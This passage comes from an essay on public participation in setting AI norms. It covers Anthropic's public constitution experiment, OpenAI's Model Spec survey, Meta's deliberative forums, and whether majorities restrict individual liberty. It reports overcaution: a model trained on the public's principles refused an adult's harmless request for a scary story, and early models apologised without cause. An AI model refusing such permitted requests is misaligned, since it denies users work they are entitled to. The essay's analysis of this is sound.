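The researchers merged overlapping statements and ended up with 75 principles. In Constitutional AI, the training method they used, a grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and selects the one that better fits a principle, and the training rewards responses like those selected. Participants had mostly written that the AI "should" or "should not" do something, so the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to choose between responses.

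The researchers tried to change the public's statements as little as possible, but rewriting them as comparisons can make a norm more demanding. For example, the statement that the AI "should not be threatening or aggressive" became an instruction to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". Any civil response satisfies the original, but the new version favours the milder of two civil responses, which people who voted for the original did not necessarily want. Anthropic's own principles mostly have the same comparative form, so the change comes from the method rather than the public's views. The researchers considered asking for the response "most consistent" with each statement in its original wording, but decided against it because it departed from a style they knew worked.

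They then trained two small models, each about the size of Claude Instant, a fast and cheap model that Anthropic sold at the time. The public model used the public's principles, and the developer's model used the 58 that Anthropic had written. Everything else was the same, including the data, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any consistent difference in behaviour should therefore come from the constitutions.

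Huang and colleagues call using the same prompts for both lists of principles "likely a mistake". Some of the public's principles had little to do with the prompts Anthropic had collected for its own list, so the training gave the model few chances to learn them.

The first versions of both models were also annoying. If someone typed "hey", the model might apologize for earlier harmful responses it had never given. The researchers traced this to the large share of training data about harmlessness and gave that data less weight until human evaluators found the balance better. How readily the models refused requests therefore depended partly on a technical setting that participants did not vote on and probably did not know existed. Two companies could train on the same public constitution and give their users quite different amounts of freedom.

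### How the two models compared

The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model got 72.3% and the developer's model got 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the public model got 85.6% and the developer's model got 85.2%. Human raters who talked to both found them about equally helpful. They rated the developer's model slightly more harmless, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

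The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, which include age, disability, religion and race, though the researchers describe the overall difference as clear but small. The improvement was largest for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

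Another test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real Americans. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to principles about impartiality. If so, the participants got roughly what they had asked for, since they had voted for an impartial assistant, not one that shared their views.

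None of these tests measured how much freedom the models left their users. The researchers did not count how often each model refused reasonable requests, and they had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution.

### The vote on individual liberty

In two of their seed statements, the researchers came close to asking the public about the area of control. One was that the AI should put "the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other was that it should put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Neither entered the constitution, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a lack of consensus across the opinion groups.

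The process put a question about "how much" to the public and produced no answer to it. This does not show that the participants did not care about liberty. Both statements are sweeping, and a sensible person could reject each of them because the answer depends on the case. A large majority could even have favoured one of them, since a statement that 80% of both groups support scores only 0.64.

When legislators cannot agree to ban something, it usually stays legal, because citizens may do whatever the law does not forbid. A trained model has no comparable presumption. When the statement on individual liberty failed, the model's 75 other principles and the rest of its training still determined what it did. A rule that demands broad agreement can therefore block a protection for individuals as easily as a restriction on them.

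This weakens the hope that if the public agrees on little, much will be left to the individual. That happens only if somebody has told the model to allow whatever the public's rules don't cover. Otherwise the model decides those matters itself.

Participants did endorse milder statements about both values. Principle 45 favours encouraging "the common good between humans", and principle 40 favours respect for "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment", and protection against discrimination. Principle 40 was another of the researchers' seeds, based on Anthropic's constitution, rather than a participant's own idea.

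The two constitutions treat freedom rather differently, as a comparison of the texts that Anthropic published shows.

| Subject | Anthropic's principles | The public's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom in general | "life, liberty, and personal security" | "the human rights to freedom", listed with equality and fair treatment |
| Thought and speech | Freedom of thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly and religion | No named right; one principle favours following the user's questions "without filter" |
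| Personal independence | Privacy, independence and rights of association | Privacy, personal boundaries and "human autonomy" |
| Content that may upset people | Unobjectionable to children; least likely to offend "a sensitive audience" | "least scary"; "most acceptable" |

Anthropic's list is much more specific about liberties, mainly because Anthropic borrowed them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the model trained on that list did not necessarily allow users more freedom. The list also includes principles under which the grader should prefer responses that are cautious, inoffensive to several kinds of audience and suitable for children. And a principle in favour of freedom of expression could mean that the model should let users express themselves, or only that it should speak respectfully of the right to do so.

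The public's principle on "human autonomy" has a similar problem. The researchers sorted statements by theme and grouped this one with others about humans ranking above AI, such as that AI should never control humans or wish to eradicate them. They seem to have taken it to be about humanity staying in charge, but it could equally mean that adults should be able to choose what they read. The researchers kept it as a separate principle without saying which meaning they intended, so the grader had only the words "most respects human autonomy" to go on.

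None of the 75 principles on the public's list protects free speech, although the researchers had included a seed statement that the AI should "protect free speech and not engage in censorship", even when dealing with harmful or offensive content. Huang and colleagues do not list the statement among their examples of those that failed, discuss its absence or report how the two groups voted on it. One group may have opposed it strongly, or support may have fallen a little short in both, and these would be very different findings about what Americans want.

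As with free speech, the public constitution has no close equivalents to the seeds on supporting democracy, respecting non-Western perspectives, prioritising marginalised communities and correcting historical injustices. Of the eight seeds that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial, only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a close counterpart there. A high threshold for agreement tends to filter out subjects on which people disagree, and individual liberty often protects people on those same subjects.

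Huang and colleagues see the generally high agreement as a hopeful sign that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". They calculated a polarisation index for each statement, defined as 1 minus the gap between the shares of votes for and against it. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passed. Agreement was therefore high, but about one voter in eight could still be on the losing side of a typical statement.

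### The frightening story

The adult who wanted a horror story was hypothetical, but the researchers got much the same refusal from the public model. They asked both models for "a very scary story about death". The developer's model began a story about Sarah, who is home alone one night when she hears a strange noise downstairs. The public model apologised and declined to provide stories with "graphic depictions of death or violence", although the request mentioned nothing graphic. It added that its role was to have a constructive dialogue.

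Huang and colleagues connect the refusal with the "least scary" principle, which only the public model had. That is plausible, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of this principle from that of the other 74, which include favouring responses that promote good mental health and that least condone violence. The text of a constitution can also be a poor guide to what a model will do. The developer's model wrote the story even though one of its principles favoured whatever would be least objectionable if shared with children.

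The participants may not have wanted this result. The researchers did not show them examples of how a principle would change a model's behaviour, which they list as something to improve. A person who agrees that a chatbot should not be scary may be thinking of one that makes threats, and may be happy for it to write a ghost story on request. The researchers could easily have found out by showing participants the refusal beside the statement.

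The refusal is also only one example, from a set that the researchers chose because the models differed. In several others, the public model was more forthcoming. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length the evidence that it was not, while the developer's model said it had no view on such controversial claims. The public model said that dogfights to the death should be banned and recommended against letting companies dump toxic waste into rivers. The developer's model declined to discuss either. The public model called death as a punishment for jumping a grocery store queue "hugely disproportionate and barbaric", while the developer's model refused to say whether it should be the penalty.

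On climate change, both models said they had no opinion of their own, but the public model also reported the scientific consensus. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity made the public model more willing to answer questions that evidence could settle and less willing to take sides in politics.

These cases make it hard to say which constitution left people freer. The public model was better for someone who wanted a frank answer about the moon landing, but the developer's model was better for someone who wanted a frightening story. Because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, counting the examples on each side would not give a refusal rate. The story example does show that a model trained on publicly chosen principles can refuse an adult a harmless, legal request that the developer's model would have granted.

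### Trade-offs left to the model

The public's constitution does not rank its principles, so it leaves open whether the principle against scariness should outweigh those on helpfulness, creativity and autonomy. Huang and colleagues admit that they left "the question of trade-offs up to the model", and think that such choices need much more human input. They also weighted every principle equally, although they expected people to care about some principles more than others.

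In many national constitutions, a right can override an ordinary law, but in this one, respect for the human right to freedom has the same formal standing as being "most friendly". Voting on which principles take priority would have been harder, because the participants would have had to say what they would give up.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, since both have to apply broad principles to cases their drafters did not foresee. Nobody blames the drafters of a constitution for leaving some questions to the courts, but a judge who balances two principles gives reasons, which later judges can follow and critics can attack. The public model turned down the story without mentioning scariness as a principle or explaining why it outweighed the user's autonomy. A user could not have known that the public had also voted for a principle on the other side.

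The participants helped choose the principles, but how much each one affected a particular conversation depended on a training process they did not control. Its designers had not tried to settle how much effect each principle should have.

### What became of the method

Anthropic adopted at least one result. When it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution. CIP, which called the experiment a success, had hoped developers would go further and build processes like this into their main models.

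In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution with a much longer document of its own, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which names several Claude models among its contributors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri objects that the new constitution runs to 79 pages without referring to the experiment or using its lessons. Abiri points out that a 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions is also a 50% divergence, so Anthropic had evidence that the public would choose differently. Abiri argues that publishing such a document makes a company's intentions transparent but does not give the company democratic authority.

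Abiri is right about the difference between transparency and authority. The case that the public's rules were better is weaker, because it rests mainly on the modest reduction in bias. The principle on disability rights suggests that Anthropic learned something from the experiment, even if the 2026 document does not mention it. Abiri's complaint is almost entirely about who decides. Abiri worries that a very thorough corporate constitution leaves too little for the public to debate, not that it leaves too little for each user to choose. A public body that wrote 79 pages of norms would answer most of Abiri's objections but might leave the horror reader no better off.

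Anthropic still seeks outside opinions. In 2026 it held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, these discussions "might inform" the constitution's content. In a study described on its *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 users explained how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Neither exercise let anyone vote on a rule. Anthropic is also working with CIP and two other organisations to review how its models handle freedom of expression, the subject of the seed statement that never became a principle.

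CIP turned the method into open-source software that any group can use, and tried it with several communities. For each question, the software has an existing model draft an answer, check it against the community's constitution and revise it, without retraining the model. One of the communities was the Second Life Project, a group for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members wanted a model that would tell them to consult a lawyer before contacting a parole officer, because standard advice often put them at risk. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this. Here, collective rules served people whom the general public might have overlooked or even voted against.

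But the members of these communities did not use their chatbots much after making them. CIP concluded that people mostly use AI alone and can usually get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by asking for it. It also noticed that people easily agree on abstract values such as fairness and respect but find it much harder to describe the behaviour they want. CIP now thinks collective rules are most useful where no individual can control the outcome, as with a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's triage system or a court's legal tools.

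That is a sensible lesson about where people need a say. Individual freedom also matters more in these settings, because a pupil or patient who dislikes the community's rules cannot switch to another chatbot. Group-aware consensus would help them if they belonged to a group that voted together. A pupil whose objection nobody else shared would depend on the rules leaving some choices to each pupil.

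## Citizens' assemblies and company consultations: what they may decide

In Anthropic's experiment, participants could write statements for one another to vote on. Most other democratic-input programmes put the organiser's own questions to the public, and the wording of those questions limits what the public can decide. If a company asks whether chatbots should write erotica, people can say yes or no for everybody, but they cannot say that each adult should choose unless the company has offered that answer or left room for it.

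### OpenAI's survey on its rulebook

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 compared public opinion with the company's rulebook, the *Model Spec*. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, but OpenAI did not ask them to read the rulebook. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons, in their own language if they preferred.

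The researchers chose the requests. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that released a cleaned version of the data, lists twelve rulebook principles that the requests covered. Most are about the manner or quality of an answer, such as being empathetic or expressing uncertainty. A few are restrictions, including bans on erotica and gore and on helping to manipulate people's political views through targeting.

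To compare the participants' rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to those rules. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, chance would give 50%, so the match is good but far from complete. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in what OpenAI calls speech boundaries: political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

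The 80% figure may overstate how much people agree with the rules. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affects how the ranker interprets the rules. Where a rule is vague, the ranker may choose whatever people usually prefer, which would make people appear to agree with the rule.

Ranking answers is also an indirect way to choose rules. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini. A participant who ranked the explicit version last may have wanted the model to refuse such requests from everybody, or may just not enjoy erotica. OpenAI asked people to rank by their own preference, so both attitudes would produce the same ranking, and only the written reasons could show which one a participant held.

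Participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Some of these criteria bore more directly on what a user is entitled to. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criterion that the model should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law received a negative score. Participants did not see each other's additions, so some scores come from only one person, but at least one participant rejected the idea that a legal request is always the user's own business. The manager's plan would harm other people, so someone who cares a great deal about individual liberty could also reject it.

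### Which changes OpenAI adopted

OpenAI drafted changes to the rulebook in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' reasons supported them. For example, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

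OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. One of those it adopted concerns political persuasion. The old text allowed general persuasive content unless it exploited the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new text makes clear that this permission covers anything written for a broad audience, on any topic and about any politician, party or campaign. For example, it now plainly allows a flyer attacking a named leader.

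OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have let the model do more. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions but deferred the change, saying it needed more research and product work to do it responsibly.

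Participants wanted more to be permitted on politics and sex than the company's rulebook allowed. But in Anthropic's experiment, the model trained on the public's principles was the one that refused the frightening story. The gap on conspiracy theories is harder to describe in terms of permission, because someone who wants a chatbot to be harsher or gentler about astrology wants a different answer rather than a wider choice.

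The case for individual choice is much stronger for erotica than for tailored political messages. An adult who reads an explicit novella at home mainly affects themselves, while a user who orders ten thousand tailored political messages affects ten thousand other people who did not choose to take part. OpenAI has raised serious concerns that erotica could endanger children and encourage emotional reliance, but age checks and user warnings could address at least part of these concerns without a general ban.

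Two months after the study, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults". Rivals, including xAI, had already introduced sexually explicit companions (Fortune, 2025). Altman's plan matched what the participants wanted, but competition may have influenced it more than the survey did.

OpenAI also says that the higher a rule is in its hierarchy, the less likely it is to adopt a change to that rule, especially at the top. This describes its policy, not what happened to the proposals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the fixed rules at the top as mostly prohibitions, meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and interference with the order in which a model follows instructions. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, which individuals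 can already change, and the least over rules that can deny them an option.

In Berlin's terms, OpenAI has kept control of the area that the public may decide. This can both help and hurt the individual, because participants cannot easily remove a fixed ban or add a new one, such as a ban on horror stories. The company's own policy protects horror readers from such a ban, but the company can change that policy. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the rulebook, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

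Even a rulebook that followed the participants faithfully would fit some of them badly. About 17 people on average judged each request in the released data. Hitzig and colleagues produced a short version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and they warn that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. They then asked 982 people, some of them new to the study, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. The answer that scored better on the crowd's criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged people's rankings for each request, the higher-scoring answer won about 75% of comparisons. Some of the difference is noise from careless ranking, but some of it is probably real disagreement.

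OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. That would give users more choice, but the study's participants were not asked whether they wanted that choice or which matters it should cover.

### The grants of 2023

The ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 were testing methods, not deciding how a particular model should behave. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes a related pilot that CIP ran with OpenAI in June 2023. Members of the American public used a wikisurvey, an online survey in which people can add items for others to compare, to rank AI risks by level of concern. CIP and OpenAI meant to use the ranking in deciding how to test models and when to release them.

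CIP's founders wanted to ask the public only what it could answer. Divya Siddarth said that you cannot ask people what evaluations they would design, and Saffron Huang added that experts know which tests are plausible. For risks, it seems sensible to have the public name its worries and experts design the tests. But a list of worries is little help in deciding what each person should be free to do. Someone may consider dependence on chatbots a grave danger and still want to choose how much to use one.

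### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, held public forums on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran them using a method called deliberative polling. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses the issues in small online groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without deliberating, so the researchers can see which changes of opinion came from the event.

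Meta chooses the topics, looking for questions that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. It says the results "inform" what it does. Its clearest example is a forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which it says played a direct role in its decision to add "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to democratic input was "very real", but Meta commits only to listening and still makes the decision itself.

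*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing 38 proposals about chatbots. Meta selected the countries, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Participants drafted questions for the experts but voted on proposals that the organisers had prepared. Several of these were about what users should be allowed to do. The table gives the percentage in favour after deliberation.

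| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73.3 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Users, informed or not, should be allowed to use chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 |

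The last proposal is close to the demand for as much non-interference as possible that Berlin found in Mill and Constant. It won a majority only in Brazil, and support fell during deliberation in all four countries, though by less than five percentage points in each. The result was not a clear defeat for liberty, because supporters still outnumbered opponents by 41.8% to 37.4% in the United States and by wider margins in the other three countries.

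The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A romance with a chatbot is ordinarily legal, so anyone who thinks users should be free to do anything legal should accept this use. Yet the general freedom was more popular than the proposal that mentioned romance, by 26 points in Brazil and about five in the United States. People seem more willing to grant a freedom in the abstract than for something they dislike. An organiser could therefore obtain a broad or narrow mandate for user freedom, depending on whether the proposal named an unpopular use.

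James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, summed up the forum in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* by saying that the public had reached a considered view of what it "should — or should not — be able to use" AI for. Participants were deciding what other people could do as well as what they could do themselves, but this wording treats the public as a single user making up its own mind. This is the slide from "me" to "us" that Berlin described.

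Before deliberation, support for letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among Americans who used chatbots than among those who did not. Non-users could have voted against this without giving up anything they currently enjoyed. The gap narrowed slightly after the discussions.

Chang and colleagues consider the weighted results representative of each country. But only about 9% of the people first interviewed took part, and 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Huang and colleagues give about the same figure for the share of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. The forum probably had a higher share of chatbot users than the general population. If so, a typical group of Americans in 2023 would have been somewhat less permissive.

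A year later, Meta consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey on 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Some proposals included individual control as an option. Participants preferred that users actively choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than accept a default or give one permanent answer, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured transparency and user control across all the topics.

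They also preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardised ones. Such tailoring differs from individual control. An agent that follows Turkish or Nigerian norms may suit most people in that country better than one designed in California, but it could suit a local dissenter worse.

### Who should decide about AI glasses

In November 2025 Meta came closer to asking Berlin's second question, in a consultation on AI glasses, which can see and record what is around the wearer. Meta and the Stanford lab asked 319 Americans who should decide how people may use the glasses in public, at work or school, and in private. The options included leaving the decision to the individual, "based on social norms and expectations", and having no rules at all. Participants rated each option separately, so they could support several. The table shows the percentage in favour of each option after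 deliberation (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Option | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide for themselves | 67.9 | 49.4 | 83.5 |
| The workplace or school decides | not asked | 80.4 | not asked |
| Governments decide | 38.9 | 36.0 | 15.2 |
| Companies decide | 23.9 | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| The AI assistant decides | 19.6 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| There should be no rules | 24.3 | 17.4 | 45.4 |

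Participants gave individuals the most freedom at home and the least where an institution is responsible for other people, much as a liberal theorist might. Deliberation strengthened this pattern. Support for individual choice in private rose by 13 points, and support for letting the workplace or school decide rose by almost 18. Even at home, many more people wanted individuals to decide than wanted no rules. The discussions help explain this difference, since many participants wanted basic privacy protections, particularly a requirement to get consent before recording others in a shared space.

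This result looks odd beside the American votes of 2023, because people allowed users more freedom with glasses, which can record bystanders, than with chatbot romances, which mainly affect the user. The comparison is loose, since the samples were different and two years apart. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference. In 2023 the organisers asked whether users should be allowed to do something, and in 2025 they asked who should decide. A person can disapprove of what a user does and still think the user should decide, but a vote on whether to allow it gives that person no good way to express both views.

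Meta sells AI glasses, so it has an obvious interest in hearing that customers rather than governments should decide how to use them. The participants' answer also does not bind Meta, which can still design the glasses to record more or less than a wearer would like. Among participants, 85.5% wanted to control when the AI processed their surroundings and to have it record only at their direction, while 16% supported glasses that always processed their surroundings and recorded automatically.

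### Consultations about AI agents

Meta also joined a forum with other companies in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft among the partners. At the forum, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question is closer to market research than to self-government. In announcing the results, Alice Siu of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said more companies would join another forum later in 2026.

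A joint forum lets several companies learn from one careful and expensive exercise. It also makes it easier for them to adopt the same norms, which would leave a dissatisfied user with fewer alternatives. Nothing suggests that these companies have agreed to act alike, but the more of them a forum includes, the more important it is to ask which choices their shared norms should leave to the user.

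The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs its own international consultations, called Global Dialogues. It held the sixth, on AI agents, with the industry-wide forum. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks what leeway and limits agents should have when they act for users, and how to trade off values such as convenience, privacy and oversight. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that developers are already settling these questions by default and that the labs should not decide them alone.

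The question about leeway concerns the agent's freedom, but limits on the agent can either increase or reduce the user's freedom. The user has more control if an agent must ask before it spends money, and less if it must never buy meat. A respondent who favours "strict limits on agents" could mean either kind. CIP can publish what people say and press companies to use it, but it has no power over the companies' models.

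### Assemblies and consultations on public policy

Public bodies and universities have mostly asked people about policy rather than how a chatbot should answer. In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva and the organisation Demoscan. The 40 members produced 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* starts from the question of what role people want AI to play in society. That question is broad enough that members could presumably have answered that many uses should be left to individuals. The organisers said they aimed to inform citizens and public debate, and a university cannot turn proposals into law.

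In May 2026, California invited every resident to take part in a consultation on AI through its online programme, Engaged California. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes drew the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Because anyone could join, the results reflect the views of residents who chose to take part, and a randomly selected sample might have had other priorities. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy, so the governor and legislature still make the final decisions.

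Individuals could not settle California's first two themes privately. One user cannot choose how much water a data centre draws or whether its owner pays for an accident, so it would be unfair to criticise the state for not leaving these matters to the individual. The third theme could cover almost anything, from AI in hospitals to what an adult may ask a chatbot at home, so the state would need to say how far its rules in that area should reach.

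In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's existing AI act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, rather than generative AI. A job applicant assessed by such an algorithm is not its user and cannot change its settings, so collective rules may be their only protection. Such rules can increase individual freedom if they stop powerful organisations from unfairly denying people opportunities.

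Other assemblies exist only as proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It was still asking for one in June 2026, when Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted the committee's vice chair on the need to prepare for changes in education, health care and public services. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of international AI governance. Landemore's proposed assembly would represent the diversity of humanity. Its organisers would have to decide the limits of its authority as well as its membership, because any individual would find it hard to refuse the decisions of an assembly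 with a strong claim to speak for everyone.

### What the organisers asked

The table below compares the processes that have taken place. Participants could not make binding decisions in any of them, either about AI norms or about which matters to leave to the individual. The organisers, or the authorities they hoped to influence, kept that power.

Most organisers asked how AI should behave or what policy should apply to everyone. Meta's forums of 2024 and 2025 are the main exceptions, because they included individual control among the answers. Participants often chose it, particularly for memory, recording and the use of glasses at home. Because other organisers seldom asked about individual control, their results do not show that the public has no interest in it. But the 2023 votes on romance show that a majority will not always favour individual choice.

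| Process | Design | Question put | Who framed it | Who had the last word | Place for individual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP and OpenAI pilot, June 2023 | Online wikisurvey of the US public | Which AI risks matter most? | CIP and OpenAI | OpenAI, for its own models | None in the question |
| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries deliberated on 38 proposals | What principles should guide chatbots? | Meta, with Stanford | Meta | Some proposals on what users may do, with one answer for everyone |
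| Meta forum on agents, October 2024 | 887 people in five countries deliberated on 19 proposals | How should agents personalise their services and interact with users? | Meta, with Stanford | Meta | User control offered as an option |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers | Which answer do you prefer? | OpenAI | OpenAI | None in the question; OpenAI separately lets users change defaults |
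| Deliberation on Colorado's AI act, October 2025 | 254 people deliberated | What should the law require of decision-making algorithms? | Stanford, using the act's proposals | Legislators | Little scope, since the people affected are often not the users |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 Americans deliberated | What should the glasses record, and who should decide how people use them? | Meta, with Stanford | Meta, for its own products | Asked directly, for three settings |
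| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in two countries deliberated | How should people use agents, and where do they see value? | Stanford and the companies | Each company | Left open by the question |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | International consultation | What leeway and limits should agents have? | CIP | Companies and governments | Indirect, since limits on agents can help or restrict users |
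| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 citizens wrote 20 proposals | What role should AI play in society? | EPFL and its partners | Public authorities, if they take up the proposals | Left open by the question |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Online, open to every resident | What should the state's priorities on AI be? | The state | Governor and legislature | None among the three leading themes |

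## What people want AI to refuse to others

Berlin argued only that a majority could vote away individual freedom. Whether people would use AI norms to restrict one another depends on what they want, and several recent surveys provide evidence about that. Their results are hard to interpret because someone can dislike a thing and still be happy for other people to have it.

### Personal and external preferences

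In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones, a distinction needed to interpret the surveys. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what you do or get yourself, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Someone who dislikes horror and wants an assistant that leaves it out has a personal preference. If they also want the assistant to refuse horror to everybody else, they have an external preference too.

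Dworkin was criticising the utilitarian idea that society should satisfy as many preferences as it can, which seems fair because everyone's preferences count equally. Suppose ten adults share an assistant, and four of them want horror stories from it. The other six don't read horror. If only people's preferences about their own reading count, four people gain from allowing the stories and nobody loses. Now suppose five of the six also want nobody to read horror. If those preferences count too, the vote is five to four against. Dworkin called this double counting, because the five get the gentle stories they want for themselves and also a say over what the four may read. The four lose because the five think badly of their tastes, and Dworkin thought this denied the four equal standing. He saw individual rights as protection from such votes.

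The best-known objection came from another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, who replied that nobody counts twice here. The five each have two preferences, and each preference is counted once in the vote. The five may also think the four are mistaken without thinking them inferior. For Hart, the wrong in taking away an important liberty is the loss of the liberty, not the unequal treatment. Hart seems to be right about the counting, and his view of the loss is close to Berlin's. But the distinction between the two kinds of preference is still useful to someone who agrees with Hart, because a company cannot tell from a survey that mixes them whether people want a setting for themselves or a ban for everyone.

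Some other preferences are hard to classify. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses filtering out objectionable preferences, or "laundering", and his list of topics includes altruistic preferences and personal preferences that rest on external ones. A rule that ignored every external preference would ignore both a wish to protect strangers from scams and a wish to stop them reading horror. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a survey in several countries, found signs in its open answers that people want to keep AI from generating sacred rituals and artistic expression. A believer who objects to AI-made versions of a rite is objecting to what others do, but may also feel that their own practice has lost something.

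Preferences about harm are easier to classify. A woman who doesn't want any AI to make fake nude pictures of her has a personal preference, since the pictures would be of her.

### What "How should the AI behave?" leaves open

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) is the broadest recent study of what people ask of AI. It analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, an older survey of English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, with few respondents from the Global South. The survey asked people to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should show and any content they did not want to see.

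The answers are ambiguous in the same way as OpenAI's rankings, because a respondent might have been setting up a personal assistant or writing the rules for everyone's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly complain that the usual way of training models on human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers, does not let people separate their own preference from their view of the public good. The table shows what information is lost when the two are not separated.

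| | Would allow it to other adults | Would refuse it to other adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants it personally** | Wants the option for everyone | Makes an exception for themselves |
| **Does not want it personally** | Dislikes it but leaves others free | Wants a rule for everyone |

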